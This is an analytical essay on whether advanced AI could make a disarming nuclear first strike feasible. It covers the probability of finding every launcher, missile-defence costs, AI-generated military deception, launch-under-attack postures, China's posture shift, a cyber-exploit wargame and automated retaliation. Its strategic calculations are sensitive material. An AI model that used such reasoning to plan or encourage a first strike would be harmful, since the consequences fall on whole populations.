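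Small chances of failure add up. If the attacker succeeds 98 per cent of the time at each of five steps (finding the target and the four above), it completes all five for about 90 per cent of targets. Its chance of dealing with every target is then 36 per cent if there are 10. A second attempt at each one it missed would raise that to 91 per cent, which is an argument for delay. But the attacker has to know which targets it missed, and the second attempt must not fail for the same reason as the first.

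Knowing how many weapons have survived may be the hardest part. The counts of launchers destroyed in Iraq and Iran are disputed, and an attacker relying on a delay of a few hours would need a more reliable count before the delay ended.

### The arithmetic of getting them all

If an attacker has an independent probability p of finding each hidden unit and destroys every unit it finds, it destroys all n units with probability pⁿ. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as n grows.

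| Chance of getting each unit | All of 10 | All of 50 | Average number left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 0.5 per cent | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 8 per cent | 2.5 |
| 99 per cent | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 0.5 |
| 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 0.05 |

A 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would be extraordinary compared with any launcher hunt so far, but at least one launcher in a force of 50 would still survive about 92 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance against each.

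A state with one submarine at sea and all its launchers in garrison gets little protection from the number of weapons an attacker would have to find, which is why Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind.

Suppose a delay raised the attacker's chance of destroying each of 50 launchers from 90 to 95 per cent. The average number of survivors would fall by half, from 5 to 2.5, which would support the weak version of the delay argument. The strong version requires destroying all or nearly all of the launchers, and the chance of destroying all 50 would rise only from 0.5 to 8 per cent.

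### When the errors are not independent

These sums assume that the chance of missing one launcher doesn't depend on whether the attacker has missed another. In practice the same software would look for all of them, using the same assumptions about what a launcher looks like and how its crew behaves. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, point out that any method of combining sensor data depends on its assumptions, and that wrong ones would mislead even a superintelligent AI.

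Suppose the software finds each of 50 launchers with 99 per cent probability when its assumptions are right. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the other side has an unnoticed decoy scheme, in which case the software finds only half the launchers. The possibility of such a scheme lowers the chance of finding all 50 only from 60 to 54 per cent. But if the scheme exists, about 25 launchers survive, whereas a failure without it would usually leave one or two. Better sensors cannot raise the chance of complete success above 90 per cent unless they also expose the scheme.

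Ignoring shared errors can also make the defender seem safer than it is. The software in this example finds 94 per cent of launchers on average. If its misses were independent, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of finding all 50, but its actual chance is ten times that. So a government cannot multiply a few probabilities together and conclude that it is safe. But nobody can tell the attacker's leaders whether the chance of an unnoticed decoy scheme is one in ten or one in two.

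### What one submarine carries

The number of surviving vehicles matters less than how many warheads they carry. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and Pimpale writes of "hundreds". Both figures refer to capacity. The British submarine on patrol carries about 40, which is still enough to devastate a large country's main cities.

An attacker that sinks nine submarines out of ten may still face 40 warheads, or several times that many. Winter-Levy thinks the escape of even one submarine would probably rule out "any meaningful notion of victory". A surviving mobile launcher would be a smaller disaster because it carries only one missile, so a count that treats submarines and launchers as equal is misleading.

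### Two cities or twenty

How many surviving weapons are enough to deter? Strategists have argued about this for decades, and Winter-Levy describes two camps.

Defenders of assured retaliation, the majority among academics, hold that a few surviving weapons deter about as well as many. They argue that if AI let the United States destroy 90 per cent of Russia's weapons, the remaining 10 per cent would still be ruinous, so winning the exchange would mean little. They also think the attempt itself is dangerous.

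Defenders of damage limitation reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, a view the US government has long held. They add that a country able to reduce the damage to itself can make more believable threats, which may strengthen deterrence even if nobody fires a weapon.

The second camp's main point is hard to deny, since losing two cities instead of twenty would spare millions of people in the other eighteen. But a leader who can still choose peace is comparing the loss of two cities with the loss of none. The comparison with twenty matters only to a leader who thinks a nuclear war may be coming anyway.

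A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps to show how much depends on this. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds completely, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, I the cost of the attack itself, and V what the attacker gains by succeeding. If waiting costs nothing, the attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

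If we leave out I for simplicity, a 60 per cent chance of success means the prize has to be worth two thirds of the damage from retaliation. With the 8 per cent chance from the table, it has to be worth about 12 times the damage, and it is hard to think of any prize worth 12 times the loss of several cities.

Now suppose the leader believes that waiting carries a probability w of an all-out war that would destroy twenty of the country's cities, and that striking first would limit the loss to two. Even with an 8 per cent chance of complete success and nothing to gain except safety, the strike looks better once w exceeds about 9 per cent. That threshold is alarmingly low for a serious crisis. The other side's leaders can make the same calculation, which gives them a reason to strike first too.

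The calculation depends on the estimate of two cities, and one overlooked submarine could raise that number to twenty. It also includes only the attacker's own cities. Pimpale notes that planners expected fallout from even a perfect strike to kill tens of millions of people in the target country.

No measurement can settle how much damage a government would accept. Winter-Levy calls this a political question that depends on the stakes and on the leaders' psychology. In his longer essay, Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to lose a city or two. That seems plausible, though a dictator whose power is concentrated in the capital might be very reluctant to lose it.

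### Missile defence for whatever is left

Pimpale largely accepts that a disarming strike has to be complete to succeed. He thinks every part of the strike will fail to destroy some weapons, such as a submarine nobody located, a launcher under cover when a satellite passed, or a silo that fired in time. Modest improvements in detection are therefore worth little by themselves. But the strike would not have to be complete if missile defences could stop the remaining missiles. Pimpale expects that a large lead in AI could make both detection and defences affordable at about the same time.

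Today's American defences against long-range missiles are far too small to stop even one surviving submarine's warheads. By Pimpale's figures, they consist of 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If a submarine survived with 40 warheads and the United States fired every interceptor, about 17 warheads would get through. A 90 per cent chance of stopping all 40 would require eight interceptors per warhead, or 320. The same chance against 200 warheads would require about 2,000. These numbers are large but not implausible, and they support Pimpale's claim that a weakened second strike is a much easier problem than an intact arsenal.

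Decoys make missile defence harder. If each of the 40 warheads travelled with ten decoys that the defence could not distinguish from it, the defence would need 3,520 interceptors instead of 320. Winter-Levy says that decoys are often much cheaper to build than interceptors, and that submarines can fire missiles from any direction. He also cites talk of the United States spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

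Pimpale answers that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. A defender whose interceptors cost $10 million each can't keep up with a rival whose missiles cost $1 million each, but could if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missiles still cost $1 million. He envisages thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground, about 100,000 in orbit, and lasers to tell warheads from decoys. So many are needed in orbit because most satellites are on the wrong side of the earth at any given moment.

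The case for a tenfold saving is weaker than the case for a large one. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 per cent on sales and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still spend 31 to 51 per cent of what they spend now, so the saving would be twofold or threefold. For a tenfold saving, AI would also have to remove between two thirds and four fifths of the cost of making and launching the rockets.

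Some of that cost is office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and design and testing account for most of the difference. Metal, fuel and factory time are less promising. Pimpale himself regards mass production as the largest technical uncertainty, because much of the knowledge is in the heads of people who run production lines.

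He also argues that very small warheads that land within metres of a silo could cut the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one. This works much better against silos than against hidden forces. A small warhead would probably miss a launcher whose position the attacker knows only roughly, so the attacker would have to choose between killing fewer people and destroying more launchers.

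A rival would see the interceptors being built, and could build more missiles and decoys or look for another way to deliver a weapon. Winter-Levy mentions Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, and bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance. Pimpale replies that Poseidon can reach only coastal targets, where sonar and ordinary torpedoes might stop it. He does not think interceptors would be easy to disguise, and estimates that building effective defences would take three to five years. The attacker would be relying on its AI to answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could introduce new ones.

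### When one side's AI outruns the other's defences

That bet depends on speed. Winter-Levy warned that a state that adapts more slowly than its rival's AI advances is vulnerable until it catches up. Military hardware changes slowly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the newest American missile submarine, whose construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could achieve a disarming capability in two to five years. If both figures are right, a rival that began designing a quieter submarine when it noticed the danger would finish years too late.

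A state can make its existing submarines harder to find by changing their patrol routes, putting out decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or sending more escorts. Launcher crews have the cheap countermeasures that Li and MacDonald described. The long time needed to build replacement submarines is most worrying if AI exposes something in the submarine itself that changes in behaviour cannot hide.

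A state also has to notice the danger before it can adapt. Winter-Levy points out that the state might not know if a rival's software had begun to extract more from intelligence the rival had already collected.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during two past periods of temporary nuclear advantage. The first was before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. The second was in 1983, when the US Navy was following many Soviet submarines and a secret American study found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. This is some evidence of restraint, but it comes from one country, and Winter-Levy adds that the submarine tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

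In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes that an attempt to disable an entire arsenal would probably leave some of it working, potentially dozens of warheads, even with the help of an early superintelligence. He distinguishes an advantage large enough to win from one large enough to win with negligible losses. Dozens of surviving warheads would rule out the second, and most people would say the first as well.

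### Geist's fog-of-war machines

Edward Geist thinks AI may help the hider more than the finder. Geist and Blumenthal describe a technique in which one program produces fakes, another is trained to spot them, and each improves in response to the other. The technique is best known for making photographs of people who do not exist, but a military could use it to imitate the radar echo or radio traffic of a missile launcher.

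The fakes need not be convincing. Geist and Blumenthal reproduce a picture that at first looks like an ordinary room but contains no object that anyone can name. A state could similarly arrange decoys, false signals and real equipment so that the scene made no sense to people or computers. Geist and Blumenthal call a system that plans such deception automatically a "fog of war machine". *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (Karadeniz, 2025), another review of Geist's book, describes a combination of fake images, false signals and radar deception.

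The hider starts with better information than the finder. It can record its own launchers from every angle and test a disguise against its own sensors until the disguise works. The finder has to train its software on whatever real examples it can collect, and the hider can contaminate those. Lin finds it absurd to think that a nuclear state would let its forces become vulnerable without trying such methods.

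Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese forces already train to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to flood an opponent's computers with useless data. Singer and Graham do not say whether missile crews take part, though it would be odd to leave them out.

Geist also argues from the theory of computation. Each new piece of data has to fit with all the others, and in the worst case the work grows much faster than the data. Suppose an attacker has found 50 suspicious vehicles, each of which may be real or fake, and has no way to judge them separately. There are 2⁵⁰ possible combinations, about a thousand trillion. Every extra vehicle doubles that number, so a delay that doubled the time available would let the computer handle only one more vehicle.

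Lin, who admires the book, gives two reasons why this may not protect the hider. Real battlefields may rarely be as bad as the worst case, and an approximate answer often takes far less work than an exact one. Both points seem right for an air force that wants to destroy most of an enemy's launchers, but they are less help to an attacker that must destroy every one, because an approximate answer may miss a launcher that then fires.

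Geist and Blumenthal concede that deception is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. They quote Bracken's remark that it is hard to prove in advance that a deception will work, so a government relying on decoys could be vulnerable without knowing it. Attackers can also use deception. Singer (2025), in *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, describes how Ukraine hid small drones in lorries and used them to destroy a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft.

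If one side's AI were far better, it might recognise fakes that had passed the other side's own tests. Pimpale and Geist would mainly have to settle how far that could go. Even the better AI could not recover a fact that no sensor recorded, such as which of two identical closed lorries has a missile inside. A disciplined hider may be safer using a crude disguise that destroys information than a clever one that imitates it.

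### A plan that nobody can try

An attacker cannot rehearse destroying a rival's whole hidden force, just as it cannot rehearse disabling the rival's command system. To be 95 per cent confident that a method works at least 99 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row. For the 99.8 per cent reliability needed against 50 launchers, it needs about 1,500.

Parts of the plan can still be tested in peacetime. A navy can predict a submarine's position, then check the prediction when the submarine surfaces near its base. Satellites can follow launchers through exercises year after year. A president might reasonably give weight to a long run of correct predictions, but they would not show how the crews would behave in a war.

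Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to trust the system enough to start a nuclear war. The system's reasoning might be impossible to examine. Lonergan (2025) notes in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that even the engineers who build AI models struggle to explain a particular prediction.

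Armed forces also need time to test a new technology, rewrite their procedures and train people to use it. Winter-Levy expects this to lag well behind a sudden breakthrough, and an attacker might lose much of its advantage in the meantime. But this delay protects deterrence only if the defender adapts at least as quickly as the attacker, and the defender has a bureaucracy too. The Soviet navy took years to respond when the Americans were trailing its submarines.

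Governments also sometimes use a system before it has proved reliable. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz's article in the *Texas National Security Review*, agrees that militaries are often cautious and that the difficulty of validating AI slows its adoption. But it also warns of periods of hype, when people believe a technology works better than it does and stop looking for its mistakes. A leader who thought an advantage would last only a few months would have a strong reason to skip the remaining tests, and the system might then be wrong about how many submarines it had found.

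## How states prepare against being delayed

A government can start preparing without proof that a rival could delay its retaliation. It can see the rival's satellites and read about its AI models, but it doesn't know what the rival's hackers have found, so it may plan for the worst. Its preparations then stay in place for years, whether or not anyone attacks.

That can leave a state worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it faces a one in 10,000 chance each year of a disarming strike. If it adopts a posture that removes this danger but adds a one in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake, its annual risk of nuclear war rises tenfold. So acting on the delay argument could do great harm even if no delay would ever have made a disarming strike possible.

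### Five ways to prepare

| Preparation | Does it remove the attacker's gain from delay? | Risk of mistaken or accidental use |
|---|---|---|
| Launch under attack | Only if the order is never more than a few minutes late | Much higher, because leaders act on warnings alone |
| Advance authority for commanders | Mostly, if they act quickly | Higher, and grows with the number of people who can fire |
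| Automated retaliation | Yes, if its sensors and links survive | Higher, because nobody may be able to stop an error |
| Higher alert and earlier dispersal | Partly, by giving the attacker more to find | Somewhat higher, and rivals may expect an attack |
| More resilient communications | Yes, as far as they shorten the delay | Little change, though complex networks have new faults |

Launch under attack is meant to save a state's silo missiles by firing them before incoming warheads arrive. But it makes a short delay more useful to the attacker, since a few minutes can be enough for the missiles to be destroyed before they launch.

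It also makes leaders depend on warnings that may be false. The usual safeguard is to wait until two kinds of sensor agree. Suppose each kind wrongly reports an attack in one minute out of every 10,000, at random. A state that relied on one kind would have a false alarm about once a week, but both would be wrong in the same minute only about once in 190 years. The safeguard is much weaker if a single fault can cause false alarms in both.

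A state can limit how long a delay lasts by authorising commanders in advance to fire, but the delay will be short only if they decide quickly. If ten commanders each had a one in 1,000 chance of misreading a crisis and firing, there would be about a 1 per cent chance per crisis that at least one did. A government can reduce this risk by requiring a confirmed nuclear explosion first, as Russia's Perimeter system reportedly does. Automating the decision prevents an officer from hesitating, but also from catching a mistake.

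Dispersal gives the attacker more to search for and can make leaders less hurried, though it doesn't shorten a delay. But it also requires crews to handle armed weapons away from their bases at a tense time, when the rival may think they are preparing to attack.

More resilient communications shorten the delay without encouraging anyone to fire sooner. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, uses network theory to explain the cost. A network of many small centres linked by many paths keeps working after losing many of its centres. A network with a few large hubs is cheaper, faster and easier to control, but losing one hub may disable it. Schneider regards duplicate centres as the safest and most expensive choice. Protecting a few hubs better costs less, but a state would struggle to prove that the protection was good enough.

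Complexity is also a danger, because if operators no longer understand how software combines their data, a small error could make them distrust everything on their screens. Schneider thinks cyber operations are more likely to cause this kind of confusion, especially among forces already on alert, than the sudden loss of a whole command system.

### China's move towards launch under attack

China is the clearest example of a state changing its posture. It used to keep its warheads apart from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after an attack, so it had little use for a few minutes of warning. According to *Launch on warning* (Gorgoń, 2026), the Pentagon described a Chinese launch-on-warning capability as an aspiration in 2019, but four years later said China was putting one into practice.

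According to the U.S. Department of Defense's latest annual report, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably launched two more warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. In December 2024, China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would need to do in a real counterstrike. The Pentagon thinks the missiles in China's new silos are very likely meant for this purpose, and expects China to keep practising for the rest of the decade.

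China may not have changed its standing orders. Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, found that China had the sensors, ready forces and command arrangements for a basic launch-on-warning posture but did not appear to have adopted it yet. Outsiders can observe silos and satellites much more easily than they can learn how commanders would respond to a warning.

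China has a strong reason to prepare to launch its silo-based missiles before an attack hits them. CSIS modelled an American first strike and expected no more than two or three Chinese intercontinental missiles to survive, even if China filled all its new silos. The silos would make the attack harder for the United States, but they would add little to China's retaliation unless China launched their missiles in time.

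The time margins may be very small. Gorgoń describes a reported case, apparently a drill, in which a brigade fired its missile and dispersed its equipment one minute before the enemy warheads were due. A delay of just over a minute would have caught the crew. The warning satellites are another weak point. Estimates of their number range from three to five, and if there are only three, losing one might blind the whole system.

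China's safeguards against false alarms also seem weaker than America's. The Jamestown Foundation thinks China probably has no firm rule that two separate kinds of sensor must agree. Chinese researchers are more interested in using AI to combine readings from many sensors into a single assessment. That can reduce random errors, but it may also hide that only one sensor detected anything. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that the writers, unlike American military analysts, worried mainly about missing a real attack.

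Jamestown is not certain about this, because China keeps its procedures secret. Some Chinese experts worry about false alarms. In the army's newspaper, one cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation.

Firing before enemy warheads land also has a diplomatic drawback for China, which promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A Chinese military text of 2013 argues that this would not break the promise if it was certain that the enemy had launched. But in 2019 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, said it would break the promise, and called on all nuclear powers to give up the idea.

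China's reasons for expanding its nuclear forces are broader than fear of delay. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that China is mainly worried about American strikes on its forces and American missile defences. Its leaders set the scale of the expansion during military reforms in 2015 and 2016, well before the recent advances in AI. The expansion therefore shows how a state may respond when it doubts that its weapons would survive, but it isn't evidence that AI caused the doubt. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) says that the worst-case predictions of some American officials are possible but not necessarily the most likely.

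### The United States and Russia

The United States has been modernising its command system since 2017. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) puts the cost at more than $77 billion, much of it to replace old analogue equipment with digital systems.

AI plays a fairly small part in these preparations so far. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon is using AI to help protect nuclear command networks from hackers, but that nuclear operations have lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis. There is also interest in using AI for warning. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software to reject false missile tracks by checking an object's speed, shape and altitude. If it works, it could be a rare way to both save time and prevent false alarms.

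American rules for warning of regional attacks make the usual trade-off, accepting some risk of a false alarm in return for more time to alert the forces under threat. The rules are in a partly censored US Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) studied in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

Decades ago, Russia built Perimeter to prepare for the loss of its leaders, and its 2024 policy may add a faster option, launch on warning. The nuclear-powered cruise missiles and underwater drones it is developing could get around missile defences, but they would not make a launch order arrive sooner.

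### A wargame about cutting off the enemy

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran a wargame to study how people would behave if they could disable a rival's nuclear command system, or feared that the rival could disable theirs. The 580 players, in 115 teams, took part online and at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent of the players were American, more than half were senior professionals, and 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

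Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear power, Our State. In the first scenario, its equally strong neighbour, Other State, stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and took control of it. In the second, more dangerous scenario, Other State invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. The two scenarios took about three hours in total.

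The researchers randomly assigned teams to four groups. Teams in the first had an exploit, a way to attack Other State's command system. Teams in the second learned that their own system had a vulnerability that Other State could exploit. Teams in the third had both, and teams in the fourth had neither. The instructions said that the exploit would probably work and would stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for "an undetermined amount of time". They described the vulnerability in almost identical terms.

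| Result | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41 per cent | 38 per cent | 28 per cent | 28 per cent |
| Used the exploit, first scenario | 45 per cent | About half as many | Had none | Had none |
| Used the exploit, second scenario | 82 per cent | 92 per cent | Had none | Had none |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21 per cent | 11 per cent | 0 | 0 |

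No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only teams with an exploit used them in the second. Fear of being cut off did not lead teams to fire first, though many scholars had expected it to. Players with a vulnerability often held back because they doubted their weapons would work.

Many teams tried to get around the vulnerability by giving lower commanders authority to fire or by automating retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war. The team planned to inform Other State of these orders.

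Having an exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote that they would try to disable or destroy Other State's nuclear forces. Of these, 20 planned only a cyberattack on the command system, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned to attack the weapons without it. Players tended to see hacking as less provocative than bombing because it was covert. One team wanted to use hacking "to buy time in preventing nuclear attack", which is close to Winter-Levy's suggestion.

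An attacker should want a delay of known length, but most of these teams acted without one. They may have been overconfident. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, although nothing in their instructions suggested they had it. But Other State was already considering a nuclear attack by then, and a government that expects to be attacked may reasonably prefer an uncertain delay to none.

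The researchers assigned the conditions at random, so comparing the teams gives fairly good evidence that holding an exploit changed what players did. The numbers are small, though. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit used nuclear weapons, and three with both. That difference could easily be chance. The contrast with the other two groups is stronger evidence. If the exploit had made no difference, there would have been less than a one in 500 chance that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons had one.

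The percentages are a poor guide to what a president would do. Players had no live opponent and no cities to lose, and no umpire told them that their cyberattack had failed. One player who pushed for a nuclear strike reported being "overruled and impeached", a much lighter penalty than retaliation. Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit more powerful than they thought realistic, and did not test a crisis between unequal states. The game supports the claim that such a weapon can tempt people to attack, but it cannot show how often leaders would attack. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* argues that governments should fund more of these experiments, since they can be used to study such choices before a real crisis.

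### The argument over automatic retaliation

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that the United States needs a "dead hand" of its own to deter an attack on Washington. If killing the president did not slow retaliation, an attacker would have less reason to try. Several wargame teams had the same idea and wanted Other State to know about it.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry that a state could also use such a system for aggression. Suppose Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to help. The threat would be hard to believe if Russia's leaders had to carry it out, because they would be inviting nuclear retaliation. It would be easier to believe if a machine would launch the attack automatically, regardless of that risk.

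In a survey experiment, Schwartz and Horowitz put this scenario to British members of parliament and the public. Respondents found the automated threats more credible and were more willing to back down. The evidence is useful because some respondents were politicians, but answering a survey is very different from governing during an invasion. The scenario also stated that the threat was automated, whereas in reality Russia would have to convince its opponents that the machine was switched on and that nobody could stop it. This would be difficult because a computer program is hard to display publicly without helping the enemy defeat it.

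Schwartz and Horowitz call automating nuclear launch "incredibly dangerous", even though they think it might work as a threat. A system built to retaliate if a capital is destroyed could use much of the same technology as one built to frighten NATO into leaving Estonia. A rival might therefore treat a defensive system as preparation for blackmail, and build its own.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, points out in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that even when a person is in charge, AI may already shape what that person sees. If software has interpreted the warning and ranked the options, and only five minutes remain, a leader may have little choice but to accept its advice. A state that rides out an attack before responding gives its leaders more time to question the software.

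### Pledges and reviews

States could promise not to interfere with one another's nuclear command systems. If they kept the promise, nobody would need to prepare against a delay caused by hacking. The main objection is that nobody could verify compliance. Schneider and colleagues note that policymakers would have to hold back their own cyber operations without knowing whether their rivals were doing the same.

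Inspectors cannot count secret ways into a computer network the way they count silos. A state could prove that it had none only by opening its intelligence agencies to its enemies. A rival could search its own networks for intruders, but it would hardly need the pledge if it could be sure of finding them all. Even an intruder it found might be there to spy rather than to attack, and the two can look alike until the attack begins.

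The wargame suggests that such a pledge would be most likely to fail in a more severe crisis. In the milder first scenario, teams that were vulnerable themselves used their exploit about half as often as teams that were not, so mutual fear seems to have restrained some of them. In the second scenario, 92 per cent used it. A pledge might still be worth having if it reduced intrusions in peacetime, because a government would then be less likely to discover one during a crisis. But a prudent government would not cancel a backup transmitter because of a pledge.

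In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but say much work remains. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that China has otherwise shown no willingness to advance talks on reducing nuclear risks, and that Beijing suspended its arms control consultations with the United States in April 2024.

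The statement does not affect most preparations against delay, because people still make the decision in all of them except automated retaliation. And neither country can check the other's software for an automatic launch rule, which an engineer might be able to add or remove without visibly changing the missiles.

Advance notice of missile tests is a more modest measure, but other countries can check it by watching for the launch. China and Russia have already agreed to notify each other of some tests. China also told the United States and several other countries before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A regular arrangement would reduce the risk that a warning officer mistakes a test for an attack, though American officials have so far failed to persuade China to accept one.

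A state can also examine its own systems without other states' agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that weapons might be used by accident, mistake or without permission. It argues that AI makes older reviews unreliable, because they may have assumed that equipment behaves as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately.

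A state can carry out these reviews without trusting a rival, but their recommendations may conflict with the need for speed. An extra three-minute check matters little to a state that can wait a day before retaliating, but if a state has only one minute to spare when launching its silo missiles, the check would cause the delay it is trying to avoid.
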